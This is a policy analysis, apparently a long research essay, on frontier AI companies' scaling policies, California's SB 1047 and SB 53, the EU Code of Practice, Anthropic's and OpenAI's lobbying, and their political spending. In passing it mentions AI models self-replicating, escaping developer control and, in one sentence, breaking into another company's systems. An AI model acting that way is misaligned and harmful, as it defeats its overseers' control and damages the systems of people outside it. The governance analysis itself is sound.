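The full shutdown in SB 1047 went beyond the pause in the companies' policies. The bill required developers to be able to halt training and switch off every copy of the model they controlled, including copies their customers were already using. The nearest equivalent in the British paper was its advice to prepare to withdraw a model quickly.

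### What survived the veto

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took some of its text from SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed. SB 1047 defined a safety and security protocol as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing risk, and SB 53 uses the same five words to define a "frontier AI framework". Both give a developer 30 days to publish any material change. The new name was closer to the industry's vocabulary, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind called their policies frameworks, as did the Seoul commitments.

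The table follows the main elements from METR and Anthropic's first policy to SB 53.

| Element | METR and Anthropic, 2023 | British paper, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, law 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | "specific observations" of danger | "specific, testable observations" | Risks "deemed intolerable" | Tests for "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Developer's own, perhaps "multiple-tiered" |
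| Required safeguards | Protections "necessary to contain catastrophic risks" | "specific additional mitigations" at each threshold | Enough to keep risks "within defined thresholds" | Cybersecurity, shutdown ability, "reasonable care" | Those in the developer's framework |
| Duty to halt | Promise to pause | "Prepare to pause" | Promise "not to develop or deploy", in the extreme | No release at unreasonable risk | None, unless the framework contains one |
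| Published framework | Yes, voluntarily | Requested | Promised | Required, with redactions | Required, with redactions |
| Outside audit | Others should be able to "verify" | "external verification" suggested | Explain outsiders' role, "if at all" | Required every year | None; describe any use of third parties |
| Penalties | None | None | None | Attorney General could sue | Civil penalties |
| Who sets the thresholds | Developer | Developer, after consultation | Developer, with "input from trusted actors" | Legislature sets the standard, developer designs the tests | Developer |

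SB 53 thus kept the requirement to write a document but dropped the outside standard. A large developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, security, the use of third parties and the risks from models it uses only internally. The developer decides how high to set the thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one. The phrase "multiple-tiered thresholds" allows a system of levels like Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

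Suppose a company releases a model that gives real help with biological weapons, even though determined users can get round its filters. Under the Seoul commitments, the company may have broken a promise, but nobody can punish it. Under SB 1047, the release would have been illegal if the risk was unreasonable, whatever the company's protocol allowed. Under SB 53, the company has broken the law if its own framework rules out such a release, but it may have complied if the framework allows release after weighing the benefits.

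SB 53 gives a company a reason to promise less. Breaking a promise to pause used to cause a company some embarrassment, but if the promise is in a framework under SB 53, breaking it could also lead to a penalty. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also written documents to meet their legal duties, separate from their voluntary policies. Anthropic lists its Frontier Compliance Framework among these documents. The separation lets a company be more ambitious in its voluntary policy than in the document the state can enforce. The most ambitious promises may therefore stay voluntary, although a court might still have to decide which document counts as the company's framework.

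The legislature departed from the industry's language, however, in defining a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A company that had planned only for disasters on the scale in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies would also have to plan for ones that do a hundredth of the economic damage or less.

The legislature also excluded dangerous information that people could already find somewhere other than another foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots. A developer therefore can't remove a risk from the legal definition by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same help. OpenAI's clause on rivals would let it make that argument under its own policy.

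SB 53 also imposes duties that have little to do with METR's outline. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The Act also protects whistleblowers. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested disclosure rules and whistleblower protections two years earlier, in a plan for regulation rather than a company policy.

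Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Anthropic groups it with New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, which is guidance on complying with the EU's AI Act, and says all three have started to require frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The Code goes further than SB 53 on when developers should stop, and is much closer to the promise made at Seoul than anything in the California law. In its safety chapter, from July 2025, signatories commit to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks, meaning its large-scale dangers to society, are acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model.

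### Government text in company policies

Companies also adopted government language. When the UK Government asked companies for their safety policies, it specified nine areas to cover, including "Responsible Capability Scaling". Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy under that heading, and Google DeepMind later used the same label for its own framework.

The label had therefore gone from METR and Anthropic to the British government, which added a word, and then to Google DeepMind. The government followed a company before another company followed it, so comparing only two consecutive texts would show just one direction of borrowing.

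METR also drew on a government announcement. One of the dangers in its 2023 outline is a model that can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems. METR noted that people also called this "self-replication" and that the White House had announced several companies' commitments to test for it. METR had researched this ability, so the White House text may have contained an idea that came from evaluators like METR.

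More recently, companies have borrowed from the law simply because they have to obey it. OpenAI had dropped manipulation as a risk category from its Preparedness Framework, but included it again in the document it wrote for California and the EU. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation, so OpenAI more likely brought it back because of the European rules.

Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are public but non-binding. Anthropic said this approach "borrows from the transparency approach we've been championing for frontier AI legislation", as well as from its earlier policies. So Anthropic had developed an idea for a law partly from its experience with its own policy, promoted it to legislators, and then brought it back into the policy. One of the roadmap's first goals was to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", a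 set of rules that would become stricter as the risks grew, so the policy also set a timetable for Anthropic's work on legislation.

### From shared wording to motive

The similarities between scaling policies and government texts don't by themselves show that companies wrote the policies to shape the law. Similar wording can arise in at least three ways, and only one of them requires a company to have asked for it.

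Shared advisers explain much of the company language in government texts. GovAI employed some of the people who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, contributed to the British paper, and supplied a supportive quotation for the Seoul press release. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor also affiliated with OpenAI, co-wrote the 2023 paper and welcomed the Seoul commitments. Chris Meserole, who is thanked in the 2023 paper, spoke at Seoul as head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. METR advised Anthropic, while its parent organisation advised the British government. People who talk to each other this often will use the same phrases whether or not anyone is lobbying. Companies still gain influence by taking part in these conversations, but a phrase that reaches a ministry this way is poor evidence of what a chief executive wanted.

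Legislators may also choose existing company practices because they are the safe choice. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that regulation can much more easily require existing practices than ones nobody has tried. California's findings support him directly, since the legislature named the voluntary frameworks and complained that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. Wiener made the same argument for SB 1047.

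What happened to the pause in California also fits Karnofsky's observation. By September 2025 companies had published many frameworks, but none had publicly halted development to comply with its own framework. Legislators who required publication could point to companies already doing it, but to require a pause they would have had to defend an untested measure a year after a veto.

But existing practice can't be the whole explanation. The EU's Code made going ahead conditional on acceptable risk without a company precedent. And Anthropic had been running filters against weapons questions since May 2025, and it reports that some other companies adopted similar ones. These safeguards worked at a known and, by Anthropic's account, reasonable cost, yet California's legislature didn't require them. It did require incident reports to the state, which weren't part of METR's outline. Legislators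 seem to have preferred duties to disclose over duties to protect, regardless of which ones companies were already performing. Disclosure rules are easier to write for a technology that changes every few months, and they bother companies less.

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's audit, ban on risky releases and outside standard, the parts that would have burdened companies most. Companies may have persuaded legislators to remove them, or Wiener may have concluded that Newsom would veto them again. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of SB 53 for members of the California Legislature, lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sources (Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project) and no AI companies. Because a bill's official backers don't control every amendment, this rules out only the possibility that a company handed over a finished draft.

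In 2026 Anthropic wrote that "the principles behind these voluntary standards", including its own, had "helped to inform" early AI policy, and it named the laws in California and New York and the EU's Code. This is a modest claim, because it credits several companies' policies together. It is well supported for California, where the legislature acknowledged the industry's frameworks in the Act. For New York and the EU, Anthropic's only evidence is that the official texts resemble the companies' policies and came after them. Both would also be true if officials had taken the idea from METR, from Seoul or from California.

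Anthropic then said that encouraging such "rigorous transparency frameworks" was "exactly what our RSP had set out to do". In 2023, Amodei had also hoped for rules on testing and auditing, and METR had wanted restrictions on a model when nothing else would contain the risk. SB 53 requires developers to describe their tests and publish summaries of the results, but it doesn't require audits, and any restriction has to come from the developer's own framework. If the aim was to shape the law, the companies' policies succeeded in California on transparency, the part that competitors could copy most easily.

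## What did the companies lobby for once laws were proposed?

Since 2022 the leading AI companies have often opposed or tried to weaken laws that would require what their scaling policies already promise, but they have seldom argued that the policies make those laws unnecessary. A company that wrote its policy to forestall regulation would likely oppose such laws and make that argument. The companies have more often argued that the wrong legislature was acting, that its rules would overlap with others, or that a bill required something impossible. Anthropic has cited its scaling policy as a reason to pass a law, while trying to limit what governments could do under that law.

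### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

In September 2022, a year before any company had a scaling policy, OpenAI sent European officials a white paper about the EU's draft AI Act. The draft reserved its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and some proposed amendments could have put general-purpose models in the same class. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, wasn't high-risk in itself, although customers might use it in risky ways. It also described its existing safeguards, including filters on its training data.

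Here OpenAI did use voluntary measures to argue against a stricter rule. But it also had an argument that didn't depend on them, since an employer who uses a model to reject applicants knows more about that use than the company that built the model. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023, after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly called for AI regulation for weeks. In May he had said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

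OpenAI had already welcomed regulation in general and resisted a particular law when it adopted its Preparedness Framework that December. This makes it more plausible that the company wanted to forestall regulation, though it isn't direct evidence of why its researchers wrote the framework.

### Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was a better test, because by the summer of 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all promised to check their models for the kinds of danger the bill covered. In the first of its two letters about the bill, on 23 July 2024, Anthropic told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it.

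At that point the bill let California's Attorney General sue a developer for inadequate precautions even if nobody had been hurt. It also created a Frontier Model Division, a state office that would issue guidance and oversee developers. Anthropic asked the legislature to abolish the division, and to allow enforcement before any harm in only three situations:

1. A company had failed to write, publish or follow a safety protocol.
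2. It had made materially false statements about its protocol.
3. There was an imminent risk of catastrophe.

Each developer would decide what its protocol contained. After a catastrophe, a court could consider the protocol's quality when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also wanted to remove some sections that had little to do with developers' safety work. One required cloud providers to check the identity of customers who bought large amounts of computing power, and another dealt with uniform pricing.

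Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what good safety practice looked like, so the law should let companies experiment and hold them liable if they did it badly. This is a sensible way to regulate many new products, but it works less well for the disasters that scaling policies address. A company facing claims for thousands of deaths could go bankrupt long before paying them, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less than the size of the harm would justify.

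The legislature accepted much of this in August. It dropped the division, reduced penalties that could apply before harm occurred, and replaced the requirement for "reasonable assurance" with a duty of reasonable care, but it kept the identity checks. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic wasn't certain of this. The letter was more favorable than the July one but did not endorse the bill.

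Amodei counted the mandatory protocols among the bill's main benefits. He pointed out that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had similar policies, but some companies had none and nothing stopped any company from misleading the public about its own. Anthropic was therefore using its scaling policy to argue for a legal duty, but it had resisted giving the state power to judge, before an accident, whether a company's policy was good enough.

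A year later, SB 53 gave Anthropic something close to the arrangement it had asked for in July 2024, in which a company writes its own framework and the state punishes the company for lying about the framework or ignoring it. Anthropic may not have caused this outcome, but its letters show that it wanted a law requiring its competitors to have a policy while leaving each company in control of what its policy said.

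### Objecting to the legislature

OpenAI also sent a letter on 21 August 2024, opposing SB 1047. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Senator Wiener that the federal government should make the rules for frontier AI because of the implications for national security. He also warned that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised the bill's provisions, and that Congress had shown little sign of acting.

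Google told Wiener that parts of the bill weren't technically feasible. Meta was most concerned about open models, because a developer that publishes its model's weights can't control how others alter or use them. Meta had no scaling policy to cite because it hadn't yet published the safety framework it had promised at the Seoul summit.

OpenAI opposed a bill that would have required it to do much of what its Preparedness Framework promised, but it did not base its argument on the framework. A company could sincerely believe that one national law would be better than fifty state laws. A company that wants no law at all could also argue this, because Congress is unlikely to pass one. To tell which motive OpenAI has, we need to know what it asks for in Washington.

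In March 2025 the Trump administration invited suggestions for its AI policy. OpenAI asked for federal preemption, which means that federal law displaces state law. In return, companies would work with the federal government voluntarily. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) describes the offer as regulatory relief in exchange for collaboration. OpenAI had told Wiener that the federal government should make the rules, but it now proposed that the federal government replace the states' rules with a partnership. Of all the companies' submissions, this one best fits forestalling, although it offered a new voluntary measure rather than the Preparedness Framework.

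Google also asked for preemption that month. Anthropic's submission didn't, and concentrated on national security, including the government's ability to test models. The two positions came into open conflict a few months later, when Republicans in Congress proposed barring states from regulating AI for ten years. In a guest essay in the New York Times on 5 June, Amodei urged legislators to write transparency rules for AI companies instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He said that his proposal would write into law what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing, and that companies might become less open as their models grew more powerful. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state regulation from the bill.

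### SB 53 and other state laws

On 8 September 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, as KQED reported. In its endorsement, Anthropic said that several companies already had similar policies, but argued that without a law they "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes in order to compete. A company trying to prevent the law could have cited the same policies to argue that it was unnecessary. Anthropic preferred federal rules but said that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, and so rejected the argument that OpenAI had made against SB 1047.

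In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked California to treat a company as complying with the state's rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He didn't oppose SB 53 by name. The proposal comes close to forestalling regulation, because a company could satisfy the state law with a commitment made elsewhere. But signing the Code is itself a way of complying with a binding EU law. The federal agreements are the weaker part of the proposal because they were voluntary.

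When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support and repeated their call for a federal standard. They differed again over a Massachusetts bill. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations praised the Senate's version for raising safety standards, while OpenAI's policy executives wrote to lawmakers objecting to the AI language and recommending a requirement like one in an Illinois bill. OpenAI's position had changed greatly since 2024, and it was now arguing about which state's rules to copy.

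| Company | Law or proposal | Position | Main objection or reason | Scaling policy cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | EU AI Act, 2022 | Wanted it narrowed | General-purpose models aren't high-risk in themselves | It had none, but cited other safeguards |
| Anthropic | SB 1047, 2024 | Support if amended, then cautiously favourable | Too much state enforcement before harm | Yes, in favour of the bill |
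| OpenAI | SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Congress should act, not California | Not the main ground |
| Google | SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Parts not technically feasible | Not the main ground |
| Meta | SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Would discourage open models | It had not published one |
| OpenAI | Federal preemption, March 2025 | In favour | Conflicting state laws | Offered a voluntary partnership instead |
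| Anthropic | Ten-year freeze on state laws, 2025 | Opposed | No federal standard in its place | Yes, in favour of a federal law |
| Anthropic | SB 53, 2025 | Endorsed | Competition could erode voluntary measures | Yes, in favour of the bill |
| OpenAI | California's rules, August 2025 | Wanted other commitments to count as compliance | Duplication | Cited the EU Code and federal agreements instead |

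The public letters are the companies' own considered statements of what they wanted, even though a lobbyist may well have told a legislator in private that the industry had the problem under control. A company that found its scaling policy a persuasive argument against regulation could have made that argument in its letter.

SB 53 required few changes from Anthropic, which already published most of what the law required. In December 2025 Anthropic said the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning such transparency practices as competition intensified. In the same post, it described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go beyond the law. Two months later it openly removed the policy's promise to pause. SB 53 hadn't required that promise, so the law Anthropic had supported protected little of the original policy.

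### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Anthropic's next proposal went much further than SB 53. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their AI research budget exceeds $1 billion a year. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

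Developers would still write their own safety frameworks, but within six months of the law's enactment they would also have to engage an independent evaluator, which would have access to their most capable models and to unredacted reports. The evaluator would publish a review saying whether it agreed with the company's risk assessment. To stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, a government agency might rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

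The framework would also let a government agency seek fines, a ban on releasing further models, or in extreme cases limits on models already in use. The agency could act if a company hadn't done the required work, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if either one's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic suggested several safeguards against abuse of this power, such as requiring the agency to go to court and forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk.

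In July 2024 Anthropic wanted the state to intervene before harm only if a company broke its own rules, lied about them or faced an imminent catastrophe. By June 2026 it was prepared to let an outsider's finding of significant risk lead to a ban. Its lobbying had moved towards stricter law in the same year that it loosened its own scaling policy. One would expect this of a company that thinks it can't accept the burden alone, and it is hard to explain if the company's main aim was to avoid regulation. A less generous explanation is that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance, an accusation that Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted it would face.

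The framework opposed federal preemption of state law unless the federal regime met or exceeded the strongest measures Anthropic had proposed. Even then, it called for narrow preemption, with no immunity from state-law liability for companies that obeyed federal law.

### The leaked draft of October 2026

In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Meanwhile, Anthropic was circulating its own bill. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October and that a version of the text was last edited on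 29 September.

The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal judge in Washington to shut a model down, and that no other federal agency could have suspended one.

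Under the draft, if an evaluator finds that a new model gives real help with biological weapons and that users can easily bypass its filters, it must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if the risk is imminent. The department must then make its own detailed case in court, where the judge owes no deference to the department or the evaluator and must weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. If the department wins, the court can halt the model for 45 days. Under the June framework, the evaluator's finding of a significant risk would have been enough for the agency to seek a remedy, even if no disaster was imminent.

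The figures of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law, as Anthropic said in its defence. But that law, SB 53, uses them to define which dangers a company must assess and report, while Anthropic's draft used them to define which dangers a government may stop. A high threshold protects the company much more in the second case. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that none of the incidents that leading AI companies had disclosed, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, caused harm on this scale.

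The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would have barred states from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

People who wanted stricter rules criticized Anthropic's draft, including some who had supported the company's earlier positions. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and did not let the Commerce Department write such standards later. Because it would also have displaced state laws, only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the draft would make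 it harder for a court to restrict a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" in comments collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. Bullock credited Anthropic with proposing more than its competitors had, and he liked the draft's rules on evaluators' access to information. But he thought that if evaluators weren't licensed, they would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. He also thought a new bill should go further than one introduced before the summer's incidents.

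Bullock also suggested that the draft is weakest on the powers to write rules and shut down models in an emergency because these are the powers that a president with a grudge against a particular company could most easily abuse. Anthropic had reason to fear this. The government had stopped the launch of its Fable model in June over cybersecurity concerns (PYMNTS, *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, 2026), and the defence secretary had designated the company a supply chain risk (Alberto, *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, 2026).

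This explains the role of the courts well, but not why the draft took the power to suspend models away from the states. That power would have been a check on danger that no president controlled. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than of the government failing to enforce them against everyone. Judging by the draft, that criticism is fair, though Anthropic could reasonably answer that any of the fifty states could abuse a shutdown power too.

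An Anthropic spokesperson at first defended the draft to Politico as "sensible policies" drawn from the June framework. But within days Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, said that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In another part of his reply, which Mowshowitz published in a second post, Cimino said he wanted to make clearer that states would keep an important role, for instance in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model. He explained that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass a law that put no limits on state or federal regulation.

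He conceded less on blocking models. He said courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial, but the standard shouldn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He was willing to reconsider the threshold. He also pointed to additions since June that the critics had tended to pass over. A court could halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release, and a company would have to report a model that escaped containment and got into outside systems. Mowshowitz agreed that covering internal use was a big improvement.

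Cimino's explanation suggests the draft was an opening offer to a Republican Congress, and a lobbyist can ask for something that can pass without secretly preferring something weaker. But negotiators normally start by asking for more than they expect to get, and Anthropic had started below its own published position. By the standard it had set in June, the draft's regime was too weak to justify any preemption. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, made the same objection.

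The draft is therefore the best evidence that Anthropic, too, would use a mild law to keep out stricter ones. It doesn't fit the simple form of the prediction, though, because Anthropic was offering Congress a law and never argued that its voluntary policy was enough. The law would have required safety frameworks, public reports and outside evaluators, most of which Anthropic already had or was arranging, and it would have made it harder for states to impose further requirements.

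### The accord, the election and a stricter proposal

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, two years after it had told Wiener that Congress should act instead of California. This is some evidence that its earlier appeal to Congress was not just a way to avoid legislation. But OpenAI made the call after its own models had broken into another company's systems, when a law looked much more likely than in 2024. A company that expects a law anyway has good reason to help write it, and national rules might have spared OpenAI stricter ones from the states.

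On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed at the White House to a voluntary accord on internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The form of the accord would suit a company hoping to forestall regulation. It covered most of the leading American developers, and Malhotra and colleagues had found that voluntary programmes reduce demand for regulation most when every company in an industry joins.

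But the government was an eager partner. Trump had dismissed calls for regulation, so there was no upcoming federal law for the accord to stop. The accord resembles the arrangements Lyon described, in which officials settle for a voluntary scheme because a stronger measure isn't politically possible. Two of the companies that signed it were also asking for binding rules that month, which made it hard for them to use the accord to argue that a law was unnecessary.

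Democrats then won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll which found that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on the choice of more than half of voters. On 19 November Trahan announced that her bill would set only a minimum, so states could keep more protective laws.

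Eleven days later Amodei took the same position. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause even if they obey the new rules. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, whereas the October draft had not included licences. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve later ones, several times longer than Anthropic's own 14-day trial period.

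He also welcomed the voluntary White House accord but warned bluntly that one company going back on its commitments would be enough to put the public at risk. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises the essay as a warning against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. No AI company's chief executive has made a statement further from the argument that forestalling predicts, which is that voluntary measures make laws unnecessary.

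Anthropic may have asked for as much regulation as it expected to get anyway, since it proposed a mild bill to a Republican Congress and a strict one after the Democrats had won. The critics' complaints may also explain part of the change, because two weeks before the election Cimino had already promised to revise the preemption clause. The essay was also only an outline, and some politicians thought it was still too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who had proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, replied that "Laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

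### What the companies spent

American companies must report to Congress what they spend on federal lobbying. Anthropic and OpenAI both spent very little when they began in 2023, and they have spent more every year since.

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $210,000 | $260,000 or $380,000, depending on the count |
| 2024 | $720,000 | $1.76 million |
| 2025 | Under $3.53 million | Just under $3 million |
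| January–September 2026 | $5.64 million | $3.75 million |

Older technology companies spend far more. Meta reported $26.29 million for 2025, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.62 million, according to Raw Story. Those totals cover all of the two companies' lobbying, including on privacy and competition law.

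Election spending is separate from lobbying, and it came from both companies and individuals. Anthropic itself gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta put $65 million into politics ahead of the midterms but took back $25 million of it, according to a report that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Brockman was also one of the main backers of Leading the Future, an organisation that can spend unlimited sums on elections and chose Bores as its first target.

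The Brockmans' donations aren't OpenAI's, and OpenAI spoke in favour of the RAISE Act when New York's governor signed it. But a legislator considering a similar bill would have seen OpenAI's president helping to fund a campaign against the man who wrote the RAISE Act. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Anthropic's $20 million shows that this is an exaggeration. The companies that published scaling policies differ on regulation. Anthropic has spent money on both lobbying and elections to get a law it likes. OpenAI has moved from opposing state laws to accepting some of them, while one of its leaders funded opponents of such laws. Meta spent the most and published its scaling policy only when the Seoul deadline arrived.

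Lobbying totals are poor evidence of motive, even for the year a company reports them. A filing lists the subjects a company discussed, but Exame points out that it doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed each provision. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic lobbied on subjects including child safety, chip exports and the cost of electricity for data centres, and OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. Lobbying on AI has also grown beyond these companies. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the share of federal lobbyists who worked on AI rose from 11% in 2022 to 26% in 2025.

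The lobbying totals are even less informative for 2023. Anthropic had only just registered to lobby in the quarter when it published the first scaling policy, and it spent at least $50,000, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Google spent $3 million that quarter and Meta $5.1 million. Among these three companies, the less a company spent, the earlier it published its policy. Anthropic may have written its policy for reasons that had little to do with Washington, or, as a new company that couldn't afford many lobbyists, it may have found that a well-argued document was the cheapest way to get officials' attention.

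## Do scaling policies win staff, customers and investors?

Apart from regulation, AI companies may have had commercial reasons for their scaling policies. They compete for scarce researchers, large corporate customers and billions of dollars of investment, and a reputation for caution could help with each. The evidence is best for staff. Customers seem to have paid Anthropic for good, dependable models rather than for its scaling policy, and its dealings with investors suggest that it didn't expect them to pay extra for a promise to stop.

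### What a pledge can tell outsiders

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how people can prove something about themselves that others can't see. Employers can't tell in advance which applicants will be productive. A degree can signal this if it is easier for productive people to get, and hard enough that only they think it worth the trouble. Employers can then sensibly pay graduates more, even if the course taught them nothing.

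Outsiders have a similar difficulty with AI companies, because they can't see how a company will behave when it has a dangerous model nearly ready to sell. Suppose a company gains hires and contracts worth 30 if people believe its scaling policy. Following the policy costs a careful company 10, mostly for testing, because it would have held back a dangerous model anyway. It costs a careless company 40, because that company must give up releases it wants to make. The careful company gains 20 by publishing a policy and the careless one would lose 10, so only the careful one publishes, and outsiders are right to trust it.

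If companies can revise their policies whenever they like, the careless company can publish one, enjoy the benefit, and change the text before it has to give anything up. Its cost falls to 5, so both companies publish and outsiders learn nothing. Outsiders will then value a policy at less than 30, perhaps at 15 if half of all companies are careful. That leaves the careful company 5 better off and the careless one 10. If only a quarter are careful, a policy is worth 7.5, and the careful company would do better without one.

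A scaling policy's value as a signal therefore depends on how hard the policy is to abandon. Karnofsky took about a year to rewrite Anthropic's, so revision was possible but took work.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), written for a research centre at Georgetown University. They distinguished four kinds of costly signal. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that it would be embarrassed to break. It can take on a cost at the outset that it will never recover, or one that it has to keep paying. It can also spend money now that it may earn back later.

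A scaling policy mostly restricts what a company can do later. Anthropic's filters against weapons questions are a continuing cost because they use computing power every day. Its research into why models behave as they do also costs money, but the company may earn that back. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that this research had had no commercial value for about four years. His interviewer had just told him that a cynic would call the company's mission marketing.

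### Where researchers chose to work

Amodei told the Bletchley summit that he had spent 10 to 20% of his time on the scaling policy for three months and had written several drafts from scratch. One of his co-founders spent half their time on it over the same period. Together they spent the equivalent of eight or nine weeks of full-time work. Chief executives have little time to spare, and Anthropic's employees were well placed to see how Amodei spent his time. But a chief executive who mainly wanted the policy to help with recruiting or lobbying might have worked just as hard on it.

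The policy also created jobs. Amodei said that several teams, including security and the team that attacks the company's own models to find weaknesses, had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. Researchers who wanted to work on safety would therefore have found more openings at Anthropic.

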